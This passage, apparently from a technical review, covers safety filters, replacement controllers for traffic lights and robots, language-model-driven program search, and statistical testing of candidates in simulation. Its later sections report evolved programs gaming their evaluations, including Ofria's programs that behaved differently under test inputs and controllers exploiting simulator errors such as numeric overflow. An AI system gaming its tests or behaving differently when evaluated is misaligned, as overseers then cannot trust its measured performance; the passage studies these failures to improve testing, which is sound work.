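dh/dt ≥ −γh

This lets the margin h shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller, at a maximum rate set by the constant γ. For the rover heading straight at an obstacle, the condition becomes u ≤ 1.6 × (γh/v − 1), where u is its acceleration and v is its speed. With an invented γ of 4 per second and a speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover may keep its speed at 0.61 m from the obstacle. It must brake at half strength at 0.51 m and at full strength at 0.41 m.

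Under the switching rule, the same rover would drive at full speed until it was between 0.41 and 0.49 m from an obstacle. The fallback would then stop it, turn it to a random safe heading and drive it until it was 0.81 m from every obstacle. The filter intervenes earlier but disturbs the journey less, because the operating controller keeps its heading and resumes full control as soon as its commands are safe.

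Near the boundary, small changes in the measurements can turn a filter's correction on and off at every step. Jäger and colleagues warn that this *chattering* wears out actuators. A filter also checks only the current step, so it may reach a state where no command meets all its conditions. If another vehicle is close behind the rover, for example, one condition may require braking while another forbids it. Mehmood and colleagues raise the same objection and add that the optimisation may perform poorly at some step. Black-Box Simplex would still have its stored plan at such a step.

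A barrier function that accounts for all the conditions and the actuators' limits would prevent such dead ends. Finding one for a nonlinear plant is an open problem, according to Jäger and colleagues, and it is much the same problem as verifying a fallback. The calculation is quick only if the command enters the plant's equations linearly. For other plants, finishing in time is hard to guarantee.

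A compromise is to blend the two controllers, giving the fallback more weight as the plant approaches the boundary. The commands then change smoothly, but the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the blend drives into it.

The rover and F-16 experiments did not include a filter, so they cannot show which method reduces performance less. Filters look better suited to plants with simple equations and strong actuators, where a small correction is usually available. Switching is safer when a rescue takes several coordinated steps, such as braking, turning and driving away. A supervisor can also use both, with a filter for small corrections and a fallback that takes over before the filter runs out of permitted commands.

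## Generating replacement rules

A fallback controller keeps the plant safe, but it usually performs the plant's normal task poorly or not at all. To restore normal performance, the supervisor can pick a stored controller, retune the parameters of the current one, retrain it on new data, or search for new rules.

| Method | Typical time | Data needed | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a stored controller | Under a second once the measurements show which one fits | A few recent measurements | Nothing outside the stored set |
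| Retune parameters | Perhaps dozens of trials on the plant | One performance score per trial | A few numbers in a fixed rule |
| Retrain a network | About two hours of fallback driving for the simulated rover described earlier | Tens of thousands of recorded steps | Any behaviour the network can represent |
| Search for new rules | A few minutes at the simulated junction | A simulation model and the current conditions | Whatever the encoding of the candidates allows |

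A stored controller is usually the best first choice because engineers have already tested it. The other methods produce something new, and the more freedom they have, the more testing the result needs. Retraining is the hardest to confine because it can cause the forgetting described earlier, whereas a search can change just one rule. However, a search needs a model of the plant in its current condition, and damage can make the existing model wrong.

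### Stored controllers and cautious tuning

*Multiple-model switching* automatically chooses among stored controllers. Engineers prepare several models of the plant, each with a controller designed for it. During operation, the supervisor feeds the same commands to all the models, compares their predictions with the measurements and applies the controller whose model has had the smallest recent error.

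A hypothetical delivery drone has models for total masses of 2, 3 and 4 kg. An extra 6 newtons of thrust should increase its upward acceleration by 3, 2 or 1.5 m/s², respectively. If the sensors measure an increase of 1.9 m/s², the 3 kg model fits best, and its controller can take over without any trials. A refinement starts ordinary parameter adjustment from the chosen model, which here would move the mass estimate to 6/1.9, or about 3.2 kg.

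The method picks the closest model even when none is close, so the supervisor should also check that the smallest error is acceptable. Covering every case in advance soon becomes impractical, since three uncertain properties with five possible values each require 125 models.

*Safe Bayesian optimisation* retunes a few parameters by testing different values on the plant itself. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the performance of each untested setting, with an uncertainty, and the optimiser tries the setting that looks most promising. The safe version tries a setting only if even the pessimistic end of its predicted range meets a safety limit.

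In a hypothetical example, a gain of 10 keeps a drone 8 degrees below its maximum tilt, and engineers assume this margin changes by at most 2 degrees per unit of gain. Gains from 6 to 14 are then safe to try. If a test at 13 leaves a margin of 5 degrees, the safe range extends to 15.5. A statistical model replaces the fixed 2 degrees with a range of likely values, but it still depends on an assumption about how abruptly performance can change, and near a stability limit the change can be very abrupt. The method also cannot reach a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe range, and the number of trials grows quickly with the number of parameters.

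### A store of rules for a traffic light

Unlike those two methods, Prothmann's traffic-light controller produces signal plans for traffic that nobody foresaw, using its rule store and evolutionary search. The store is a *learning classifier system*, a set of if-then rules with a running record of how well each has worked. Prothmann adapted it from XCS, a widely used learning classifier system.

Each rule pairs a signal plan with lower and upper limits on the traffic flow for every signal group (a set of lights that always change together). The rule matches only if every measured flow lies within its limits. It also records the predicted average delay, the typical error of that prediction, and a fitness that is higher for rules with accurate predictions.

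In the recommended setting, a plan runs for at least two cycles before the controller chooses again. The controller then collects the matching rules and selects the plan with the lowest expected delay. If several matching rules recommend the same plan, it averages their expected delays, weighted by fitness. For example, if two rules for plan A have expected delays of 20 and 30 seconds and fitness values of 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 29 seconds. If the only matching rule for plan B has an expected delay of 26 seconds, the controller selects plan B. After a plan has run, the controller moves the expected delay of each rule that recommended it a fifth of the way towards the measured delay.

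The fitness weighting helps only when several rules recommend the same plan. Usually only one rule recommends a new plan, so that rule's expected delay counts in full even if its fitness is low. If the simulation underestimated the plan's delay, the controller will soon run the plan at the junction and correct the estimate from the measured delays. But the controller may never run a plan whose delay was overestimated, because it always selects the plan with the lowest expected delay and never tries another just to learn from it.

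If no rule matches the current traffic, the controller starts an evolutionary search and meanwhile does the following:

1. It finds the rule whose plan the search originally optimised for the most similar traffic, measured by the Euclidean distance between the two lists of flows.
2. It copies that rule and widens the copy's limits just enough to include the current flows.
3. It checks that the plan has enough capacity for every signal group. If not, it discards the copy and tries the next most similar rule.
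4. If no rule passes the check, it activates a default plan.

Suppose a junction has two signal groups with flows of 700 and 380 vehicles an hour. The controller has stored one rule with a plan for flows of 600 and 400 and another with a plan for 300 and 300. Their distances from the current flows are about 102 and 408, so the controller copies the rule for 600 and 400. If that rule covered flows of 540 to 660 in the first group, the copy covers 540 to 700. The plan gives this group 24 seconds of green in a 60-second cycle, and its lane can carry 1,800 vehicles per hour of green. Its capacity is therefore 720 vehicles an hour, so the copy passes at a flow of 700 but would fail at 750.

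When the search finishes, its plan enters the store as a new rule. For each signal group with a measured flow M, the rule should cover flows up to a tolerance w on either side, without exceeding the plan's capacity C. The thesis prints the two limits as

min(M − w, 0) and min(M + w, C)

The first "min" appears to be a misprint for "max". With M = 700 and w = 60, the printed formula gives a lower limit of 0 instead of 640, so a rush-hour plan would also match an empty road at night. Falling traffic would then never trigger a search. Prothmann says the range covers traffic similar to M, which fits max(M − w, 0).

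The tolerance determines how often the controller has to search. Prothmann tested three values in a simulation of six morning hours, starting each time with an empty store.

| Tolerance, vehicles per hour and lane | Average delay | Searches | Stored rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22.7 s | 85 | 158 |
| 60 | 23.0 s | 53 | 94 |
| 80 | 23.7 s | 36 | 61 |

He chose 60, because the narrower range saved only 0.3 seconds per vehicle and needed about 60% more searches.

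A widened copy can postpone the use of the plan that should replace it. In a hypothetical case, the copy's expected delay is still the 20 seconds that its plan achieved in lighter traffic, although the actual delay is now 30 seconds. The search finds a plan with an expected delay of 24 seconds, but the controller keeps selecting the copy until the copy's expected delay exceeds 24 seconds. Each run raises that expected delay by a fifth of its difference from 30 seconds, to 22, 23.6 and then 24.9, so the old plan runs three times before the new one is used.

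### The evolutionary search

Prothmann's search uses an *evolution strategy*, a method that improves lists of numbers by repeated variation and selection. The numbers, or genes, describe a signal plan, and each list also carries a step size σ that sets how strongly mutation changes it. The search starts with μ parent plans, which may be random or include the best plan known so far. Each generation then goes as follows:

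1. The program picks two parents at random, regardless of their fitness.
2. It recombines them by taking each gene from one parent or the other at random and averaging their step sizes.
3. It mutates the step size and then uses the new step size to mutate the genes.
4. It decodes the result into a signal plan and estimates the average delay.
5. After producing λ offspring in this way, it keeps the best μ plans from parents and offspring together.

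The two mutations are

σ′ = σ × e^N(0, τ) and x′ = x + N(0, σ′)

where N(0, s) is a normally distributed random number with mean 0 and standard deviation s. For a plan with n phases, τ is 1/√(n + 1). With three phases, τ is 0.5, so a typical mutation multiplies the step size by something between 0.6 and 1.65.

Selection adjusts the step size, so nobody has to choose a schedule for it. Large steps are useful early on, when most plans are poor, and small steps are useful near the best plan, where a large change usually makes the plan worse. Offspring with a suitable step size are more likely to have good genes and survive, which keeps that step size in the population.

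The encoding ensures that every candidate is a valid plan. One gene, x₀, sets the cycle length and the others are weights for the phases:

cycle = shortest cycle + x₀ × (longest cycle − shortest cycle)

phase i = its minimum + (xᵢ / sum of all weights) × spare time

The spare time is what remains of the cycle after subtracting the transitions between phases and all the minimum phase lengths.

In an invented example, a junction has three phases of at least 10 seconds each, 15 seconds of transitions and a cycle of 45 to 120 seconds. A candidate has a cycle gene of 0.6 and weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Its cycle is 45 + 0.6 × 75 = 90 seconds. The transitions take 15 seconds and the minimums 30, which leaves 45 seconds to distribute by weight. The phases receive an extra 9, 13.5 and 22.5 seconds, so they last 19, 23.5 and 32.5 seconds.

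Suppose this candidate, which has a step size of 0.1, is paired with a parent that has a cycle gene of 0.4, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, and a step size of 0.2. Recombination might produce a cycle gene of 0.4, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and a step size of 0.15. Mutation might then reduce the step size to 0.12 and change the cycle gene to 0.45 and the weights to 0.12, 0.40 and 0.32. The offspring has a cycle of about 79 seconds with phases of 14.8, 26.1 and 22.9 seconds. Its weights add up to 0.84 but don't need to add up to 1, because the formula uses only their proportions.

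The search therefore spends no time on invalid plans and does not need to repair them. This holds only while all genes stay between 0 and 1, so the software must correct any gene that a mutation pushes outside that range. A negative weight, for example, could shorten a phase below its minimum.

Prothmann estimated the delay with either Webster's formula or a traffic simulator. The formula is fast enough for 1,552 evaluations per search, which covered 16 parents and 64 generations of 24 offspring. For one junction's morning peak, he also used the formula to calculate the delay of every feasible plan, and the lowest average was 25.98 seconds. The evolution strategy found optimal timings in the vast majority of its runs. The simulator can evaluate more kinds of signal control, but it is much slower and its results vary with the random arrival of vehicles. For searches with the simulator, he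 reduced the parents to 8 and the evaluations to about 400.

### Results at two simulated junctions in Hamburg

Prothmann tested the complete controller in simulations of two real junctions. K7 has three arms and seven signal groups for motor traffic, while K3 has four arms and ten such groups. Starting with an empty rule store, he simulated the same working day from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. three times in a row, using flows from a traffic census. He repeated each three-day run ten times with different random arrivals. For comparison, he also simulated the plans Hamburg used at the junctions, one for the morning and one from noon.

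| Junction and method of estimating delay | Delay reduction, day 1 | Delay reduction, day 3 | Searches, day 1 | Searches, day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K7, Webster's formula | 13.7% | 14.9% | 85 | 38 |
| K7, traffic simulator | 15.4% | 16.6% | 131 | 29 |
| K3, Webster's formula | 20.9% | 21.2% | 99 | 59 |
| K3, traffic simulator | 20.8% | 23.2% | 145 | 33 |

The controller achieved most of its improvement on the first day, while it was still building its store. Experience from earlier days mainly reduced the number of searches. The controller still needed dozens of searches on the third day, although the average traffic was identical, because a rule applies only when all seven or ten flows are within its limits, and random arrivals can easily push one outside them. In the runs with Webster's formula, the store also filled up at 200 rules, and some had to be deleted.

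At K3, the controller did slightly worse than the city's plan at the start of the morning peak. Traffic was rising steeply and the ten-cycle flow estimate lagged, so the controller chose plans for the lighter traffic of some minutes earlier.

The runs with Webster's formula are more convincing because they did not use the same simulator both to score the candidates and to stand in for the road. The reductions were nearly as large, even though the formula is a much cruder model than the simulator.

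The comparison with the city's plans is less convincing. A timetable with a separate optimised plan for each hour might have achieved much of the same reduction without any search during operation, but Prothmann did not test one. The real K3 also adjusts some green phases to approaching vehicles, whereas the simulated city plan always gave these phases their maximum length. Prothmann expects this simplification to matter little because it affects at most four signal groups. The experiment shows that the controller can configure itself for an ordinary working day, but not how well it handles irregular events such as accidents and football matches, which were a main reason for building it.

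### Searching for predicted traffic

If a search takes several minutes, the traffic may change before the plan is ready. In *Towards a decentralized intelligent traffic management system*, Sommer proposes starting the search with predicted flows instead of current ones, so that the plan could be ready when the traffic arrives.

The forecasts would have to be accurate. In *Using a Neural Network for Forecasting in an Organic Traffic Control*, Sommer, Tomforde and Hähner trained a neural network on traffic data from a Hamburg junction to predict flows five minutes ahead. Its typical error from Monday to Thursday was 49 vehicles an hour. They report this as 4.6%, which matches the error as a share of the highest flow in the data, 1,050 vehicles an hour, so the error is proportionally larger in light traffic.

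An error of 49 is close to Prothmann's tolerance of 60 vehicles an hour per lane. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the forecast for a single-lane signal group falls within the tolerance about 78% of the time. For ten such groups with independent errors, all ten forecasts fall within it only about 8% of the time. The real figure should be higher, because quieter lanes probably have smaller errors and roads with more lanes have a larger tolerance. Even a rule that doesn't match the actual traffic would often be the nearest one available for widening. Sommer and colleagues tested the network separately from the traffic controller, so its effect on delays remains unknown.

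### Why the search leaves the control logic alone

In all these experiments, the search changes only the timing of the signals. Prothmann doubts that it could also rewrite the control logic, the program that decides when to extend or end a green phase. He cites safety reasons but does not elaborate.

His caution is reasonable because a program is harder to check than a fixed-time plan. A fixed-time plan repeats exactly, so checking one cycle covers all the others, but a program's response can depend on everything the detectors have registered. A fault may appear only after a rare combination of events, such as a bus arriving during a pedestrian phase while one detector is stuck, and a simulation covers only the combinations that somebody included. A search through thousands of programs is also likely to find some that score well only because the simulation leaves something out.

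However, the signal's built-in safeguards would still prevent crossing streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time, whatever program chose the phases. At worst, a faulty program would probably keep a side road waiting or cause a long queue. Prothmann's objection is much stronger for a plant without an independent safety layer, where the new program's commands would go straight to the actuators.

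A search could also change the order of the phases without rewriting the program. Four phases can repeat in only six orders, so an engineer could inspect them all. Prothmann notes that creating new orders during operation would require a table of clearing times between conflicting streams and a check that every signal group turns green at least once. Sommer plans to let the search choose from a predefined set of permitted transitions, which could save time by avoiding slow ones.

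### Replacing the whole strategy

*An Approach to Anytime Learning* (Grefenstette and Ramsey, 1992) introduced Anytime Learning, which replaces a robot's entire strategy instead of a single rule. Grefenstette and Ramsey tested it in a simulated cat-and-mouse game where a tracker had to stay within a certain distance of a randomly moving target. A strategy is a complete set of if-then rules for the tracker's speed and direction.

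One module plays the game with the current strategy while another runs an evolutionary search for better ones in a simulation model. A monitor tests whether the average and variance of the 50 most recent observations of the target's speed and turns still match the model. If they don't, it updates the model and restarts the search. At regular intervals, the search's best strategy replaces the current one if it performs better in the simulation.

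This gives the search more freedom than Prothmann's, because the rules in a strategy can evolve to work together. It is also riskier, because a new strategy can change the robot's behaviour in every situation, while a bad signal plan affects the junction only in the traffic that its rule matches. The decision to adopt a new strategy depends entirely on the simulation. In *Combining Experience with Quantitative Models*, Grefenstette and Ramsey suggest that the monitor might also compare expected with actual performance, which would catch some strategies that work only in the model.

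Prothmann's criticism that Anytime Learning has to relearn old lessons applies to the original version, but Ramsey and Grefenstette's *Case-Based Anytime Learning* stores the best strategies with the conditions in which they worked. When the search restarts, half of its first generation comes from the strategies stored for up to five similar earlier conditions. A quarter comes from the previous generation, an eighth consists of general-purpose strategies, and the last eighth behaves more or less randomly in case the conditions are entirely new.

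In a long experiment, the conditions alternated 30 times between a fast target and one that turned sharply. The version with stored strategies almost always did significantly better than the version without them. But when the target both moved fast and turned sharply, experience with each condition on its own helped little. The stored strategies must also perform well in simulation again before they take over, whereas Prothmann's controller can apply a stored rule immediately.

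In another experiment, unnecessary restarts reduced performance. The target's size had no effect on the game, but the monitor treated a change of size as a change in conditions. When the size changed every 50 rounds, the search kept restarting before it had made much progress. The monitor should therefore ignore irrelevant quantities, although designers may not know beforehand which ones are irrelevant. All these results come from simulation. Grefenstette and Ramsey had bought two mobile robots for physical tests but had not yet run those tests.

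### Robots that recover from damage

Damage makes the search harder because it also invalidates the simulation model. A perfect gait for four intact legs is useless to a robot that has lost part of a leg. The robot could try random movements to find a new gait, but Josh Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover cannot safely run hundreds of thousands of trials, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

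*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that first repairs its model of its own body. The robot moves and records how its body tilts. An evolutionary search then produces several models that could explain the measurements, and the robot next makes the movement for which the models' predictions differ most.

For example, one model may have a shortened leg and another a jammed joint. The robot can distinguish between them by making a movement for which they predict different tilts, such as 2 and 15 degrees, but not one for which both predict 5 degrees. Once a model explains the measurements well, a second search uses it to find a gait. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot updated its model and found a different way to walk.

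Intelligent Trial and Error, the method Cully and colleagues (2014) present in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, skips the diagnosis and does most of the search before anything breaks. It uses a simulation of the intact robot to build a map of thousands of different behaviours and their expected performance. For a six-legged robot, the map sorts gaits by how much each leg touches the ground and keeps the fastest gait of each type. This variety is essential because an ordinary search for the fastest gait might return a thousand small variations that all depend on the same leg.

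After damage, the robot tries a promising gait and measures its speed. A statistical model then adjusts the expected speed of every other gait, with larger adjustments for gaits more similar to the one tried. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s for gait A, 0.28 for B and 0.25 for C, but A reaches only 0.10 on the damaged robot, 0.20 less than expected. If B's similarity to A is 0.9, its expected speed falls by 0.18 to 0.10. If C's similarity is 0.1, its expected speed falls by only 0.02 to 0.23, so the robot tries C next. The actual method also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is still uncertain. The robot stops testing when its best measured speed is close to the highest speed the model still expects from any gait.

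Cully and colleagues tested the method on physical robots and report that the robots adapted in less than two minutes. The use of physical robots makes their evidence stronger in this respect than the evidence from the traffic controller or Anytime Learning. The recovery time excludes building the map, which takes far more computing but happens before the robot goes into service. The method assumes that at least one behaviour in the map still works after the damage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a related method, *Reset-free Trial and Error*, which makes the same assumption and also starts from a map of behaviours.

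The choice of approach depends largely on how much a failed trial could damage the plant. A small walking robot can stumble a few times and continue, but a damaged drone may be destroyed in its first bad trial, so it would need a fallback controller that can still fly it and a limit on which behaviours it may try. Repairing the model first lets the robot reject bad gaits in simulation, but this takes longer and fails if none of the candidate models can represent the damage.

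### Programs written by language models

A language model can do the recombination and mutation. It receives the code and scores of some successful programs and writes a changed version. An evaluation program runs and scores the new version, and the best programs become examples for the next round. The model's changes can draw on published methods, and they produce working code more often than random changes, which usually produce code that does not run.

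*EvolveSignal* (2025) applies this method to fixed-time traffic signals. The candidates are Python functions that calculate a signal plan from traffic flows. In a simulation of one junction, the resulting functions reduced average delay by about a fifth and stops by nearly half compared with Webster's method. The reduction in delay is similar to Prothmann's at K3, but he compared his system with the city's plans, so the two figures do not show which search is better.

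Prothmann's search finds a plan for one traffic situation and has to run again when the traffic changes, while the *EvolveSignal* search finds a formula that a junction could use to calculate plans for new traffic without another search. A formula needs more testing than a single plan, because an error in it could appear only at flows that the simulation never included.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar search at Google DeepMind that produced a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule scores each machine by comparing the processor time and memory that a job needs with what the machine has free. The search evaluated candidate rules in a simulator built from past workloads. After further tests on workloads the search had not used, Google put the rule into service and measured an average recovery of 0.7% of its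 computing capacity.

The search ran offline, separately from the live data centres, and people decided when to install the result. It addressed an efficiency problem, in which a poor assignment mostly wastes capacity, a milder failure than a crash. Google preferred the rule to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it, which would matter even more to someone approving a replacement after a fault.

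In neither experiment did a language model write a new controller in response to a fault on a running plant. For a traffic light, Prothmann's encoding would remove some of the risk. The generated program could output only a cycle gene and phase weights, and a separate, verified program could turn them into a plan. Every plan would meet the minimum phase lengths even if the generated program contained errors, but a faulty program could still give a busy road only the minimum green time all day.

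## Testing candidates in simulation

A supervisor can use a simulator both to rank candidates during a search and to decide whether the best one should control the plant. Ranking only requires better candidates to get better scores, so a simulator that adds five seconds to every delay can still rank them correctly. A release decision depends on the accuracy of the score itself, and on rare failures that barely change an average. A ranking error wastes part of the search, while a mistaken release puts a bad controller in charge of the plant.

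The release test should use scenarios that were not used in the search, because candidates can overfit to the scenarios that selected them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes an extreme case. Ofria was evolving small programs that copied themselves, and he wanted to remove every mutation that made them copy faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment, always with the same inputs. Copying still became faster, because the surviving programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. After he randomised the inputs, programs evolved to copy faster only some of the time, which let them pass by chance. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in normal operation.

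New scenarios in the same simulator still contain its modelling errors. A second simulator, preferably one that another team built on different assumptions, can expose a candidate that depends on an error in the first. A second simulator won't help if both leave out the same effect.

### Noise in a traffic simulator

Prothmann measured how reliable the delay estimates were from the traffic simulator AIMSUN, which simulates each vehicle individually. Random numbers determine when vehicles arrive and how they drive. A *seed* is the number that starts the random sequence, so two runs with the same seed have the same random traffic.

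He simulated the Hamburg junction K3 for periods of 30 minutes to 4 hours. Some runs began with a *warm-up* of 15 or 30 minutes, during which traffic moves but the simulator records nothing. He repeated each combination 100 times with different seeds, in light traffic and in a morning peak that exceeded the signal plan's capacity.

Computing time grew in proportion to the length of the run, but the noise in the estimated delay fell more slowly. Halving the noise in an average normally takes about four times as much data. In the four-hour runs without warm-up, the standard deviation of the estimated delay was 0.16 seconds in light traffic and 1.03 seconds in the overloaded peak.

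Warming up the simulation made no useful difference in light traffic because a single junction fills quickly. In the overloaded peak, runs without a warm-up underestimated the delay because the queues were still growing. Prothmann recommends a 30-minute warm-up for the peak when the delay estimate must be accurate. The warm-up did not improve the ranking of plans, though, because the ranking depends only on their relative delays.

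One long run was better than several short ones. In the overloaded peak, the noise was 1.03 seconds for one four-hour run, 1.48 for the average of two two-hour runs and 1.60 for the average of four one-hour runs. In light traffic the noise was about equal for all three, but restarting the simulator took extra time, so with equal computing time it was 0.19 seconds for four short runs and 0.16 for the long run. One long run at a fixed demand is therefore suited to measuring a single traffic situation precisely, but a release test also has to cover different situations.

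The largest improvement came from testing all candidates with the same random seed, a technique called *common random numbers*. Prothmann compared the city's morning plan with a slightly worse variant and counted how often the variant scored better when each was run once.

| | Light traffic | Overloaded peak |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay, city's plan | 19.1 s | 33.3 s |
| Average delay, variant | 19.5 s | 34.3 s |
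| Wrong order with different seeds | 9.2% | 29.2% |
| Wrong order with the same seed | 6% | 8% |

The benefit comes from the variance of the difference between two scores:

variance of difference = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two scores and ρ is their correlation. In the overloaded peak, σ₁ was 1.58 seconds and σ₂ was 1.24 seconds. With different seeds, ρ is zero and the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 2.0 seconds, twice the true difference between the plans. With a shared seed, the scores are correlated because a burst of arrivals that delays one plan also delays the other. If the noise is normally distributed, the 8% error rate with a shared seed implies a correlation of about 0.9, which reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.7 seconds. In light traffic, the improvement from 9.2% to 6% could be due to chance,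 since it is based on only 100 comparisons.

Similar plans were harder to rank than random ones. Webster's formula put about 22% of pairs in the wrong order in a set of 50 random plans and 23% in a set of 15 good ones. The simulator needed 10 minutes of simulated traffic to do better than the formula on the random plans and 75 minutes on the good ones.

For a search with a fixed time budget, Prothmann got the best results from 45-minute runs in every generation except the last, which used three-hour runs. He used the same seed throughout. This might have favoured plans that suited one pattern of arrivals, so he simulated each winner again with ten seeds for almost four hours each. Searching with a fixed seed did as well as the alternatives. A signal plan has only a few adjustable numbers, which limits how closely it can fit one pattern. A neural network has many more, so the result may not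 hold for one.

These experiments measured the simulator's precision but did not test its accuracy. Prothmann did not calibrate his road models against observed traffic, because he wanted to study the learning method rather than tune a particular junction. When he used AIMSUN as both the road and the test model, he ran them with different random seeds and gave the test model only the traffic flows that detectors had measured. This kept the test model from reproducing the road's random events, but both models were still built on the same assumptions about how people drive.

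### Selection bias

The best score in a search is usually better than the candidate's true performance, because selection favours lucky candidates as well as good ones. For example, suppose 100 signal plans all have a true average delay of 40 seconds, and each is tested once with independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. The lowest score will on average be about 32.5 seconds, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the true delay.

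A longer search makes this worse. The best of 10 equal plans would score about 35.4 seconds and the best of 1,000 about 30.3, even though their true delays are the same. If the junction's current plan had a true delay of 38 seconds, the supervisor would replace it with a worse one while predicting a gain of more than 5 seconds.

Retesting the winner with new seeds exposes the error, because those seeds played no part in choosing the winner. The average of ten new runs has a standard deviation of 0.95 seconds, so it will nearly always lie between 38 and 42 seconds.

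In a real search, the candidates also differ in quality. If their true delays also had a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the winner would score about 29.4 seconds but have a true delay of about 34.7 seconds, so half of its apparent advantage over the average plan would be real. In general, the fraction of the advantage that is real equals the variance of the true delays divided by the total variance of the scores. This fraction shrinks late in a search, when the remaining candidates are similar.

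Sharing a seed reduces selection bias but does not remove it. If the noise in the equal plans' scores had a correlation of 0.9, the winner would appear 2.4 seconds better than the average plan instead of 7.5. But the shared part of the noise would move all the scores up or down together, typically by almost 3 seconds. The supervisor therefore needs new seeds for the release decision, and should test the current plan with those seeds too.

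The retest also must not be used to choose among candidates. If ten equally good finalists were retested with ten runs each and the best was picked, that plan would score about 38.5 seconds, again better than its true delay. Either only one candidate should go to the final test, or the chosen finalist should be tested again on another set of seeds.

### What passing a test proves

The 3/n rule given earlier for a monitor's errors also applies to a controller's failures. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The rule follows from the probability that a controller with failure rate p passes n runs:

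(1 − p)ⁿ

A controller with a failure probability of p = 1/1,000 per run has about a 5% chance of completing n = 3,000 independent runs without a failure. A controller with a higher failure rate would be less likely to pass. If one run fails, the number of runs needed for the same bound rises to about 4,700, and if two fail, it rises to about 6,300.

What a failure rate means in practice depends on the length of a run. If each run represents an hour at a junction, a rate of 1 in 1,000 allows a failure about every six weeks. Prothmann's timings suggest that 3,000 one-hour runs in light traffic would take his computer about 47 minutes, much longer than the search itself.

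The bound applies to one candidate that the engineer chose before the test. If the candidate fails and someone repairs it, the repaired version is a new controller and the count of runs starts again. If the engineer tests many candidates and keeps one that passes, it may have passed by luck. With 20 candidates that each fail on average once in 1,000 runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all 3,000 runs.

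The runs must also be independent samples of the conditions in which the controller will work. Suppose a team builds its 3,000 runs from 30 recorded days, using 100 random seeds for each day. If a failure depends on the day's traffic pattern, the test contains only 30 independent samples and the bound is closer to 1 in 10. Even with 3,000 independent runs, a condition that occurs on average once in 5,000 runs has a 55% chance of never appearing, and a condition missing from the simulator cannot appear.

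Tests of a neural network may show that it is accurate, that the test inputs were varied or that they activated most of its neurons. Zheng and colleagues consider such results limited evidence about the safety of the whole system, which also depends on what the other components do with the network's output.

### Searching for failures

Random testing finds rare failures slowly. If 1 scenario in 100,000 makes a candidate fail, 3,000 random runs have only a 3% chance of including one. *Falsification* uses an optimiser to search for these scenarios. It requires a safety rule with a margin, like the timed rules described earlier, and the optimiser adjusts the scenario to make that margin as small as possible.

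The hypothetical drone has to bring its tilt below 10 degrees within 0.3 seconds. In an invented test, it does so with a margin of 5 degrees in a 6 m/s gust and 3 degrees in an 8 m/s gust. The optimiser then tries stronger gusts and different timings and loads until the margin becomes negative or its time runs out. An evolutionary search like the one that produced the signal plans could do this by assigning higher fitness to smaller margins.

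Falsification works best when the margin shrinks gradually as the test inputs get closer to causing a failure. If a software error occurs only at one exact speed, the margin may not shrink at nearby speeds, and then the optimiser does little better than random testing.

Without limits on the disturbances, falsification may also return a scenario that will never occur, such as a hurricane. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for likely failures instead. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances one step at a time, and receives a large reward for making the candidate fail and a penalty for each improbable disturbance. The penalty is usually based on the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so that the sum of the penalties reflects the probability of the whole sequence. For normally distributed gusts, the penalty is z²/2 plus a constant, where z is the gust's size in standard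 deviations.

Suppose two three-step wind sequences would both make the drone fail. One has a single gust of 5 standard deviations and two calm steps, with a total penalty of 12.5. The other has three gusts of 2 standard deviations, with a total penalty of 6. The penalties differ by 6.5, so the second sequence is e^6.5, or about 665, times as likely, but an engineer who tested only single gusts would miss it.

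Neither method gives a failure rate, because the scenarios are not a random sample of normal operation. A search that finds no failure also proves little, since a better optimiser might have found one. The methods therefore supplement random testing, and all of them depend on the accuracy of the simulator. A simulator error may waste an engineer's time by producing a failure that could not happen in reality or, more dangerously, may make a bad candidate look good.

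### Candidates that exploit simulator errors

A search keeps whatever raises the score, including behaviour that works only because of a mistake in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* documents several cases.

Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that swam in simulated water. His simulator calculated motion with a simple method that was accurate at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors in fast movements. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors drove them forward at unrealistic speeds. In later work by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells to save computing time. The search produced tiny robots that sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes moved them along.

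Feldt's 1997 case is the closest to a replacement controller. He evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. Almost immediately, the search returned solutions that scored as nearly perfect, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

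These anecdotes show that exploitation happens, but not how often. The researchers noticed it because they watched the behaviour or distrusted a result that came too easily. A supervisor that automatically installs the highest-scoring candidate has no such check, so it should treat a sudden, very large improvement as a reason to hold the release.

Testing on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but a candidate can also overfit to the machine it is tested on. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real reconfigurable chip to distinguish two signals. It worked perfectly, but only at the temperatures in his laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. A controller that passes its tests on one drone could similarly fail on the rest of the fleet.

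Most of the reality gap comes from less spectacular errors. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) evolved gaits for a four-legged robot whose movements depended on just two numbers. The best gaits from ten searches covered an average of 1,294 mm in ten seconds in simulation. On the real robot, the same gaits averaged 411 mm, with a standard deviation of 425 mm.

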